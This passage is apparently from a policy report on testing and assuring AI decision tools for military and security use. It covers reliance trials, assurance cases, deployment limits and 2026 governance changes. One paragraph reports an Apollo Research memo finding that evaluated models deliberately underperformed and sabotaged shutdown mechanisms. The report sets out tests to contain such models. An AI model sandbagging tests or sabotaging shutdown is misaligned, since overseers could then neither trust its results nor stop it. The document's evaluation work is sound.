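Figures from an exercise can mislead if analysts choose for themselves when to consult the tool in real work. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Assuming the drug never prevents a death, this suggests a 12.5 per cent chance that it caused a given user's death. Among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, two of the 1,000 users die, as do 28 of the 1,000 non-users. At the trial's death rate without the drug, we would expect 28 deaths among those 2,000 people if nobody took it. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. The numbers are contrived, but analysts might likewise open the tool only when they are unsure, and its influence on those decisions could then be far greater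 than the exercise suggests.

### Influence without visible advice

All these methods start from advice that somebody saw, but a tool can change decisions without giving any advice. Analysts do not look at the day's 9,415 unflagged images, so they miss the ten launchers among them. Evaluators who examine only the flagged images will find 90 launchers but cannot tell how many the tool missed.

Measuring this influence therefore also depends on the daily random sample of unflagged images. If evaluators check one in 20 of these images for a month, they can expect to find about 15 launchers, which would imply that the tool missed about 300. Chance alone could put the estimate between roughly 170 and 500, but that is still precise enough to distinguish a tool that misses a tenth of the launchers from one that misses half.

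Sampling more heavily where misses are likely also helps. Suppose seven of the day's ten missed launchers are among the 500 images that scored just below the threshold. Opening half of those 500 and one in 50 of the others takes slightly less work than opening one in 20 of everything, and finds about seven times as many launchers. Each launcher found in the first group then counts as two in the estimated total, and each one found in the second counts as 50. The estimate improves only a little, because it still depends heavily on rare finds among the low-scoring images.

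The order of a list can affect a decision as much as its contents. If sites are listed by the tool's score, a commander who has time to discuss only five may never reach the sixth. In an exercise, testers can randomly swap the positions of sites with similar scores and check whether a site's position affects its chances of being chosen.

A tool can also set the pace of work. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the average weight that experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with a ten-second countdown. Analysts may therefore rely more on a system that produces flags faster than they can check them. Evaluators could measure this effect by comparing the quiet and busy sessions of a trial.

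Some of an AI's influence shows up only in the information that people stop collecting. The theoretical paper *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives an example in which someone deciding whether to treat a patient can pay for diagnostic tests. When an AI signal perfectly identifies severe cases, the decision maker stops testing. The treatment decisions become about 18 per cent less valuable, but the saving on tests more than makes up for the loss. Analysts in an intelligence cell might stop requesting second images for the same reason. The saving might be worthwhile there too, but the files would contain less evidence for checking the tool later.

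Decisions made with the tool become the data for the next version. The cell learns whether a site held a launcher only if it sends a drone there, which Ben-Michael and colleagues call the selective labels problem. If the tool is good at finding launchers in open country, the drones fly over open country, and the next version is trained on their pictures to find launchers there. The cell's records will show steady improvement even if the tool finds nothing in forests. To detect this, the commander would occasionally have to send a drone to a random site that the tool or the analysts had passed over. With five drones a day, one such flight a week would use about 3 per cent of the flights.

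### Withholding advice in live operations

Exercises can't fully reproduce real work, so evaluators may want to withhold the AI's advice in live operations. But somebody could die because an analyst didn't have a warning that was available. If the tool detects incoming rockets or warns that a target is a hospital, this risk rules out withholding advice, and evaluators should rely on exercises and replay.

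The objection to withholding advice is weaker when nobody knows whether the advice helps. Dane County withheld its risk-scoring formula in half of live hearings, where people's freedom was at stake. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when officials had the advice and 58 per cent when they didn't. But there was no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates or days in jail, so the people whose hearings went ahead without the formula don't seem to have been worse off.

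The county decided to stop withholding assessments before it had the study's final results. According to a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, withholding was to stop after two and a half years, and from January 2020 every eligible defendant in custody would get an assessment. The final report came four years later. An end date makes withholding easier to accept, but a unit should also decide in advance what result would lead it to drop the tool.

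A military unit could begin with reversible decisions, such as where to send a surveillance drone. A senior analyst outside the experiment could see all the tool's output and step in if it showed something urgent, as long as those cases were marked in the records. If units are getting a tool gradually anyway, commanders can draw lots for the order and compare units that have it with units still waiting. No unit then loses a tool it would otherwise have had. But if there are only a few units, they may be too different for the comparison to prove much.

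Even a well-run experiment may reveal little about an AI system's effect on the mission. According to the Pentagon's 2024 testing frameworks, tracing such effects may be an insurmountable problem without causal models and instrumentation. Detecting them can also require very large samples. An experiment needs about 170 independent cases in each group to have the standard 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in recommendations from 45 to 60 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in the share of successful missions from 50 to 52 per cent, it needs nearly 10,000 missions with the tool and as many without it.

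A causal model is an explicit account of what affects what, which lets evaluators measure each link separately. In the launcher cell, a flag affects whether an analyst accepts a site, which affects whether the commander sends a drone. If a flag raises the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points, and acceptance raises the chance of a drone flight by 25 points, the flag raises the chance of a flight by about 10 points (0.40 × 0.25). This holds only if the flag has no other route to the commander and acceptance has about the same effect at different sites. If a neighbouring unit repeats the flag in its own summary, the model has to include that second route.

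Instrumentation is the built-in ability to record each link. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, which in an autonomous system means recording what the software perceives and chooses as it runs. For a tool that advises people, half the links involve people, so the cell's software would also have to record when an analyst first committed to a judgement and whether the flag was already on her screen.

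## Combining the findings and setting deployment limits

The launcher cell now has a score for its detector, results from a trial with its analysts and a count of the hours they have. An official has to decide from these whether the cell may use the tool, and for what purposes. In safety-critical industries, engineers support such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. An *assurance case* has the same structure but can support other claims, such as that a tool finds enough launchers to be worth the staff time.

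In an assurance case, the writer explains how the test results bear on the decision, which test reports alone don't show. She states a claim and the conditions in which it should hold, then argues from the evidence that it does. She also lists reasons the claim might be false, which engineers call *defeaters*. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe defeaters as the established answer to the complaint that people who write safety cases look only for evidence in their favour. A case for the invented tool might start like this.

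| Part | Launcher cell |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cell may use the tool's flags to choose where to send the next day's surveillance flights |
| Conditions | Current version at its usual setting, open country without snow, trained analysts, a second image for every flag |
| Argument | The tool finds most launchers, analysts remove most of its false flags, and enough analysts are on duty to do so every evening |
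| Evidence | A test on the unit's own images, a trial with analysts, duty rosters and timed reviews |
| Reasons it might fail | The enemy changes its camouflage, analysts check less carefully outside a trial, or staff are short on the busiest evenings |

Before testing, the cell set requirements for each step of the argument. (All the figures are invented.) The tool had to find at least 85 per cent of the launchers and raise false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of the other images. It found 90 per cent and raised false alarms on 5 per cent, so it met both technical requirements. Analysts were allowed to accept at most 15 per cent of false flags, but in the trial, with about 30 seconds per flag and no second image, they accepted 30 per cent. A second image might lower that rate, but nobody has tested this, and checking every flag that way would take 39 analyst-hours a day when the cell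 has 20.

The official can't approve this claim but may be able to approve a narrower one. At its stricter setting, the tool raises 169 flags a day instead of 585, and the full check takes about 11 hours. Even if analysts still accept 30 per cent of false flags and reject 10 per cent of correct ones, 68 per cent of the images they pass on will show a launcher, compared with 35 per cent at the usual setting. But they will pass on only 63 images of launchers a day instead of 81.

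Analysts could make up most of the difference in the nine hours left over. If they spend that time on unflagged images that are five times as likely as average to show a launcher, they will find about 16 more. The official could therefore allow the stricter setting for 90 days, provided the cell first repeats its trial with second images and meets the 15 per cent requirement.

### Averages and essential conditions

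Averaging the results into a single number can hide low scores. Suppose the tool scores 95 out of 100 for detection, 90 for resisting decoys and 98 for speed, but only 40 for how well analysts reject its mistakes and 51 for review capacity. The average is 75, which is above a pass mark of 70. If the supplier adds another technical test and the tool scores 100 on it, the average rises to 79, although nothing in the cell has changed.

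It is safer to name a few essential conditions and not let strong results elsewhere offset a failure on any of them. By that standard, the tool fails on reliance and review capacity, however fast it is. Its speed may even make things worse, because analysts who are already short of time will receive flags sooner and in larger batches.

A technical improvement can sometimes solve a human problem. If the supplier cut false alarms by 90% at the usual setting, the cell would have about 140 flags a day and could check them all in nine and a half hours. Evaluators would see this when they redid the staffing calculation, and the tool would then meet the condition. Averaging the results would raise the tool's score for its better detector without anyone checking whether the analysts could now manage the work.

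Requiring a system to meet every essential condition makes it more likely that a sound system will fail by chance. Suppose a programme sets ten essential conditions, and a good system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test by accident. If the tests are independent, the system has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. Officials should therefore keep the list short and test each condition on enough cases to make accidental failures unlikely. Average scores are still useful for choosing between systems that meet every essential condition.

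### The British system card

Much of the evidence for such a case belongs to the supplier. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes a *system card* that suppliers and British security bodies would fill in together. Powell and Oswald, of the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, based the design on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and on a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

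The card has six sections: a summary; the mission and its legal basis; the supply chain; performance and security; ethics; and plans for training, monitoring and review. It covers the whole system, including safeguards outside the model. The agency also uses it to explain why it prefers AI to other ways of doing the job, which uses it prohibits, and when it will next review the card. The people who assess the evidence must be separate from those who supply it.

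Powell and Oswald wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary model cards, which let a supplier enter an opinion instead of a test result. They recommended guidance on what counts as adequate evidence, and contracts that let the customer audit the supplier and require the supplier to report faults. They also noted that agencies must set their red lines. One interviewee asked whether a supplier's refusal to reveal the source of its training data should be a red flag in defence.

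They considered requiring a full flowchart of claims and evidence for each system, but such charts are laborious to write and hard to review. The card is easier to complete and compare, though it leaves more of the reasoning to the reader. The launcher cell's card would put detection results in the fourth section and staff training in the sixth, so a reviewer would have to notice for herself that the tool produces more flags than the trained staff can check. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can become a rubber stamp if reviewers lack skill or diligence.

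There is no public sign that an agency has adopted the template. The British government's portfolio of assurance techniques includes it, in The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, which acknowledges that the method needs considerable staff capacity and that suppliers may be reluctant to share information. The OECD also lists the method in its catalogue of AI tools, but neither listing shows that anybody uses it.

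Two years after the proposal, Karner and colleagues adopted its definition of assurance and listed "internal model and system cards" among current approaches, but did not say that any of them followed the template. They also described Bailo, a store of models and model cards built by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Each card in Bailo goes through a technical review and then a policy review. But Bailo predates the 2024 proposal, so it isn't evidence that the proposal had an effect. An agency could still be using the template in secret.

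### Security accreditation is a different question

The card puts performance and security in one section, which is convenient but could encourage the common mistake of treating security accreditation as evidence of performance. Accreditation is permission to run software on a particular network, based on evidence that it protects the information there and keeps attackers out. That evidence does not show whether the software finds launchers, so a tool accredited for a top secret network may still be wrong most of the time. An excellent detector may also be too insecure to install.

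The two approvals also go out of date for different reasons. If the unit moves its images to another company's servers, it must review accreditation, but the detector's accuracy probably hasn't changed. The accuracy figures may no longer apply if the unit moves to a snowy valley, though accreditation is unaffected. An assurance case should therefore list accreditation as a separate essential condition, not as evidence that the tool performs well.

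Some tests are relevant to both approving officials. For example, an enemy who paints a pattern on a lorry roof to fool the detector is attacking the system, and the attack also lowers the detector's recall. Evaluators should report the results of such tests to both officials.

### JSP 936 and the level of approval

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out who may accept the risk of using AI. It requires an ethical risk rating for every AI use, based on how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. Decisions on minor and moderate risks stay within the service or other large organisation concerned. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole department, such as its investment committee. Severe and critical risks both appear to go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases,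 to ministers. AI used in applying force gets special attention, as do novel or contentious uses.

The required level of approval depends on the rating for *residual* risk, meaning the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. This makes sense for a control that engineers have tested, such as a fuse, but is less safe when the control is a person. Suppose wrong flags from the launcher tool would be a major risk without human review and a moderate one with it. On paper, the tool would need only the lower level of approval. But the cell can give the full check to only about half the tool's flags, so the control isn't working as intended and the lower rating is wrong. Whoever signs the rating should ask for the reliance trial and the staffing figures before lowering the rating because of human review.

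The directive also requires measures that constrain what a system can do, and suggests limits on where and when it operates and which functions it performs. Teams must demonstrate the system's performance with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools it relies on were still in development. A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) said the department's implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence said their biggest challenge was the shortage of qualified and experienced staff. The report is the department's own assessment, and it doesn't give the number of systems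 that officials restricted or stopped, so it can't show how often the rules have changed a decision.

### The dispute over risk thresholds

Approval levels specify who decides, but not how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies are taking over the decision about acceptable risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr argued that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk, and elected representatives, regulators and the public should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

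A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a threshold that somebody has already justified. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses safety cases to set the threshold. They also object to unquantified claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". When companies use safety engineering terms for such claims, a military official may believe that a system has met established standards when it hasn't. Khlaaf and West make a similar objection to general benchmarks, because a model's score on puzzles doesn't show that it can help identify a target. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general.

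The companies don't appear to have published a reply. Apollo Research's memo *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) makes the best case for newer kinds of test, though Apollo evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and so has an interest in the matter. The memo reports that models under evaluation have deliberately underperformed and sabotaged mechanisms for shutting them down. A model that can underperform on purpose could make every other test result in an assurance case unreliable, and an evaluator who examined only ordinary failures might miss the deliberate ones.

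Apollo Research proposes adding tests for such behaviour to the Pentagon's existing developmental and operational testing. Agencies would record the results they expect before testing, start with low-stakes work on unclassified information, and return a model to developmental testing if it behaved worryingly. Contracts could specify acceptable failure rates. Because a clean result can't prove that a model would never deceive its users, agencies would also test whether their controls could contain a deceptive model.

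This is a good answer to the objection that new tests must replace old ones. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because the memo proposes using failure rates but gives no figures. Traditional methods may be enough for the launcher tool, which sorts images and pursues no goals. An AI agent that searches databases and drafts recommendations needs both traditional and new tests.

Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The Ministry of Defence is more willing to use that threshold. Where AI supports or replaces an existing method, including human judgement, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable, and they may aim for the new method to be at least as good overall. But a tool could miss fewer launchers than the analysts do and still miss every launcher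 hidden under a certain kind of netting, which an enemy could learn to exploit. The launcher cell should therefore also set a limit on failures of that kind, whatever the tool's average performance.

Khlaaf and West acknowledge that society may need years or decades to agree on thresholds. Until then, approving officials can at least write down the failure rate they are accepting, so that others can challenge it.

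### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose the cell runs 300 independent trials and sees no serious failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. A 1 per cent rate would mean about 50 serious failures in 5,000 cases.

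If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower than this limit. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the cell would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1 per cent.

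Whether 1 per cent is tolerable depends partly on what counts as a case. If each case is a drone flight, the cell needs almost three years to reach 5,000 cases at five flights a day, but it needs under nine days if each case is a flag at the tool's usual setting.

Safety engineers classify safety systems by failure rate, using safety integrity levels that Khlaaf and West reproduce. At level 2, a system fails between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the times people need it, and at level 4, between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent. They need 2,995 for 0.1 per cent and 29,956 for 0.01 per cent. Software can process 30,000 images overnight, but analysts taking four minutes per image would need about 2,000 hours.

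The trials also have to be independent. If ten analysts do 30 each, and each analyst's answers are as similar to one another as they were in the cell's earlier trial, the 300 results contain about as much information as 26 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Repeating the same few scenarios has a similar effect, because the tenth run of one scenario adds little information about untried scenarios.

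Trials with people therefore can't establish that very rare disasters are rare enough. For those disasters, the official has to rely on an analysis of how the system could fail and on safeguards that, unlike the Patriot crew's check, don't depend on the same evidence as the software.

### From findings to limits

A *deployment limit* allows a unit to use a system only where there is good evidence for doing so. The launcher cell might start with the limits below, whose figures are again invented.

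| Limit | Starting point | Finding that would loosen it | Finding that would tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Analysts trained on this version | New analysts do as well after the same training | Some trained analysts can't predict where the tool fails |
| Task | Choosing sites for surveillance flights | A separate evaluation supports another task | Staff reuse the flags for strikes |
| Place | Open country without snow | Recall in snow reaches 85 per cent on enough images | Checks of unflagged images reveal many misses in one area |
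| Pace | 300 flags a day | More trained analysts are on duty, or a shorter check works as well | Analysts accept more planted false flags near the deadline |
| Human review | A second image for every flag | A trial shows that one image is enough for some types of flag | Analysts accept more than 15 per cent of planted false flags |
| Duration | 90 days | Two periods pass without a serious problem | Nobody has carried out the monthly checks |

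Each limit is based on a different finding, so one good result shouldn't loosen all of them. High recall in snow supports use in snow, but gives no reason to shorten the human review there. Several findings in the right-hand column can have more than one cause. If analysts accept more false flags near the deadline, for example, the head of the cell could lower the daily maximum or move the deadline.

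Limits also need enforcement. The software can block images from outside the approved area, or stop after 300 flags. It can't detect whether a commander is using the evening's recommendations to plan a strike, so a person must check that they are used only for the approved task.

### The evidence needed to loosen a limit

Loosening a deployment limit should usually require stronger evidence than tightening one, but how much stronger depends on the stakes. Suppose the cell moves to a snowy valley where analysts without the tool find 60 launchers a day. With the tool, they would find 75 if it works in snow but 30 if it doesn't, because they would concentrate on its flags and search less elsewhere. A ten-day test would determine whether the tool works in snow.

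If the tool works, waiting for the test means the cell finds 150 fewer launchers than if the official had allowed the tool at once (the gain from allowing it, *G*). If it doesn't work, allowing it at once means the cell finds 300 fewer over the same ten days (the loss, *L*). The official should allow it at once only if the chance that it works is above *L* / (*L* + *G*), which here is 300/450, or 67 per cent.

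Good monitoring lowers the required chance. If daily checks of unflagged images would expose the problem after two days, the loss falls to 60 launchers and the required chance to 29 per cent. A unit that can discover failures quickly and switch the tool off can reasonably accept weaker evidence at the start. This doesn't apply if the first failure could kill civilians, because monitoring can't reverse those deaths. *L* is then so much larger than *G* that the official would need to be almost certain.

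People often leave the harm of delay out of such decisions because it is hard to see. An inquiry can investigate a drone sent to photograph a lorry, but nobody files a report about a launcher that went unnoticed because the tool that would have found it was still in testing. The Ministry of Defence warns that without appropriate assurance it might use systems too soon, while they are unsafe, or too late. There is also a bias towards approving tools too early, because suppliers gain from early approval and a commander in a crisis may count the launchers the tool would find and forget those it would miss.

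Tightening the limits on a tool also has drawbacks, since analysts may go back to a worse method. But a temporary restriction is easy to undo, so a credible warning should be enough to justify one. If analysts suspect that the enemy has begun using decoys, the head of the cell can require two reviewers for a week while somebody investigates. A permanent restriction should require evidence about as good as the evidence for loosening the limits, because the cell will lose the tool's benefits for as long as the restriction lasts.

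### Expiry dates and triggers

An approval with an expiry date lapses if everybody forgets about it, instead of continuing by default, and people who want to keep the tool have a reason to collect evidence. The date should leave them enough time to do so. At five flights a day, the cell will have 300 flights after 60 days, so a 90-day approval leaves 30 days to examine them and write up the results. Reviewers should start early enough that the approval doesn't lapse in the middle of a crisis, when an official would be tempted to extend it without reading the evidence.

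Some events should prompt new tests before then. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), its manual for operational tests of AI, requires programme managers to define criteria for retesting after fielding. The test plan must also include monitoring of changes to the design or surroundings, and identify which measures to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. For the launcher cell, a new satellite or the departure of several trained analysts should prompt new tests, as should a model update or a move to different terrain.

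A trigger based on performance needs enough cases to detect a change reliably. Suppose the cell plants 20 false flags a week, and analysts normally accept 15 per cent of them. If seven acceptances in a week trigger a review, chance alone will cause a review in about 2 per cent of weeks. If the acceptance rate doubles to 30 per cent, this trigger will still fail to detect the change in about three weeks out of five. A second trigger, of 18 acceptances among 80 planted flags over four weeks, would detect it about 95 per cent of the time. These figures assume independent answers, so with only ten analysts the triggers would be somewhat less reliable.

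### After a model update

Engineers can rerun technical tests automatically after every update, but analysts may catch fewer of a tool's mistakes even when its scores improve. Suppose the old version makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 images and the new one makes 40, but 30 of those 40 are on images that the old version got right. Analysts will then encounter these new mistakes on the kinds of images where they have learned to trust the tool, so they may overlook them.

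An update that improves detection can also leave the cell without enough time to check every flag. Suppose a new version, at the stricter setting, raises recall from 70 to 85 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 per cent. It would find 15 more launchers a day, but it would raise 382 flags instead of 169. Checking them all fully would take more than 25 hours, and the cell has only 20 hours available.

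The Ministry of Defence requires projects to involve users in testing software updates and retrained systems. Repeating every human test after every small change would be wasteful, so the amount of retesting should depend on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Security patch, with identical output on the test images | Automated tests only |
| Retrained model or new threshold | Technical tests, analysts' predictions of the tool's output, a short reliance trial, the staffing calculation |
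| New screen or new kind of output | The full trial with analysts, including a busy session |
| Same software, but new staff, a new unit or a tighter deadline | A short reliance trial, the staffing calculation, the exercise in which analysts try to stop the tool |

The last row is easy to overlook because no engineer has changed the system. Other human tests can wait for the regular review. For instance, retraining a detector is no reason to interview analysts again about whether supervisors punish delay, unless the flags now arrive faster.

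The unit needs to be able to undo an update that goes wrong. The Department of Defense tells test organisations to support automated alerts and the means to disengage a fielded system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The contract should therefore let the unit keep a working copy of the last approved version. Its test results still apply only if the rest of the system hasn't changed. For example, an earlier detector may perform badly on images from a satellite that went into service after the detector was tested. Analysts also have to know which version they are using so that they know which mistakes to look for.

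The cell should practise returning to a safer mode before it has to, and time how long the change takes. For the launcher tool, that mode could be the stricter setting or no tool at all. Working without the tool is safe only if analysts can still search images well by themselves, and that skill may fade after months of checking flags. The cell could maintain it by doing one evening's search a month without the tool, which would also provide a fresh measurement of its baseline.

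## How governments and suppliers have justified changing the limits

The launcher cell changes a limit when a finding justifies it. American officials changed several real limits on national security AI in 2026, mostly for other stated reasons, such as speed, competition with adversaries and control over suppliers. Those can be good reasons, but a commander who hears that officials have removed a limit will want to know whether anyone tested what happens without it.

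Some of these limits dated from October 2024, when President Biden's White House issued a memorandum on AI in national security systems and in military and intelligence work, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required agencies to assess risks and run tests before other uses. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 and gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. Agencies could keep their own policies until they revised them.

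### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) had already set out a new approach in an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He told CDAO, which leads the department's adoption of AI, to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Future purchases of models are to depend heavily on whether a supplier can meet this deadline.

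Hegseth justified the 30-day deadline by saying that models improve quickly and the department shouldn't be using ones that are "months or years old". That is a fair point about language models, since an old one may well make more mistakes than its successor. But the deadline runs from the release date whatever the model is for, so an assistant that drafts travel policies gets the same 30 days as a model that helps to rank targets.

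Thirty days is enough for automated tests. The launcher cell could probably also fit in a one-day trial with twenty analysts if it had the images and script ready, but it couldn't design a trial from scratch, run it and act on the results in that time. The deadline is a target for delivery, so a unit could still hold a model back. But Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast the department's seven leading AI projects deploy, and a project manager who takes an extra month for testing will look slow in them.

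He also ordered measures of usage and mission impact, and future funding will depend mainly on these. Mission impact is worth measuring, but doing so is hard. Usage is easy to count but can mislead, because it can be high even when analysts accept every flag without checking it.

The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" he wanted removed. The board can't waive operational testing of major programmes, because Congress has made it a legal requirement. But it could presumably waive the requirements to withhold a set of test images from developers and to plan how to evaluate the human-machine team, because both come from a Pentagon manual. The strategy doesn't specify what evidence the board needs, how long a waiver lasts or who must be told about it.

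Hegseth also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", which had until then covered principles such as traceability. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy uses the term to call for models without ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and for supplier usage policies that do not restrict lawful military applications. CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for "objectivity", and officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

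The strategy leaves the older principles in place but directs CDAO to align existing guidance with it. A model could meet both new conditions even if an investigator couldn't find out which image a recommendation came from.

All this rests on the argument, which Hegseth also made in his January speech, that delay is a bigger risk than a model that doesn't always behave as people intend. For some systems he is surely right. A base under attack from drones may be better off with a mediocre defence today than a good one next year. But the strategy applies this judgement to every system without citing test results or an estimate of the harm past delays have caused. For a tool that helps choose targets in a city, unintended behaviour could easily be a bigger risk than delay.

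Hegseth proposes replacing slow testing with giving tools to operators, collecting feedback within days and continually updating the tools. This could reveal problems that no laboratory would find. But it works best for errors that users notice, so it would seldom reveal launchers that the tool missed.

### What NSPM-11 requires

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) rescinded the 2024 rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Trump said the change was needed because earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and let agencies depend on single suppliers while competitors pressed ahead. He gave no example of a useful system that the old rules had blocked.

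The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) nevertheless imposes substantial duties. Agencies must rigorously test all the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't designed for. For the launcher tool, reliability would cover its performance in open country, and robustness would cover its performance in snow. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it.

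These definitions would be a good start for a test plan, but NSPM-11 doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or explicitly require testing people and the system together. It orders a training curriculum, which may help analysts but won't show how many incorrect flags they accept.

Under the contract provisions, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on modifications should help evaluators, because an update they don't know about can make their test results out of date.

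Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. A supplier could therefore lose its contract because of its conduct even if its product had passed every test. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, including for testing.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum, NSPM-11, pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but not surveillance that is lawful and authorised, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

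### The documents due in September and October

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for the governance policy and for an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due on 3 October, along with a joint strategy for risk management and assurance.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the revised weapons directive has come out. The directive matters to evaluators because a weapon's category affects which reviews it must pass. If two offices classify the same drone differently, one may send it for a senior review that the other thinks unnecessary. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the existing definitions needed an update.

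Outsiders can't infer much about the test methods from what has or hasn't been published online. Officials only had to submit the methods to two people at the White House by the deadline, at suitable levels of classification. Publication follows "where appropriate". If the methods stay secret, outsiders won't know whether they cover analysts as well as software.

The Pentagon had meanwhile revised a targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The military approved the new version in April but did not publish it. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress may require complete autonomy.

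A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the changes drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future security. That is some evidence, but its value depends on what the games tested. A wargame can show that a side that waits for human approval loses to a faster one, but it can't be used to measure how often the AI would pick the right targets if the players assume that it does.

The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice. The move from current practice to that future would be much easier to judge if the military published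 what it expects a system to demonstrate first.

### Two ways to write an exception

The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) revised AI directive took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override law, regulation or government-wide policy.

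The department's stated purpose is to advance innovation and governance while managing risks to people's safety and rights. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because a ban written in 2025 may prohibit a harmless tool that nobody had thought of, and rewriting a directive takes time. But "technical and operational reasons" need not include a test result, so an official could satisfy the requirement by describing how useful the tool would be.

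To its critics, the waiver makes the safeguard negotiable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thought any competent AI officer could explain away a conflict with other policies.

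The directive still bars improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and predictions of their future behaviour. Those limits could matter for a $125 million contract that, FedScoop reports, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (part of DHS) awarded in September. The services would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before they happen. The agency said it would check any AI in the contractor's work against the directive. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reports that anyone has used the waiver, so the criticism concerns what the rule allows.

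A less conspicuous change, to the rules on human oversight, may affect more decisions. The earlier directive required oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used in significant or final decisions. The new one requires it when the use is "high impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. This can be hard to determine. If a border officer searches a traveller after seeing a risk score, a nervous manner and an odd itinerary, whether the score was a principal basis depends on how much it influenced the officer, who may not know. To apply the definition honestly, an agency will sometimes need to run an experiment comparing officers' decisions with and without the score.

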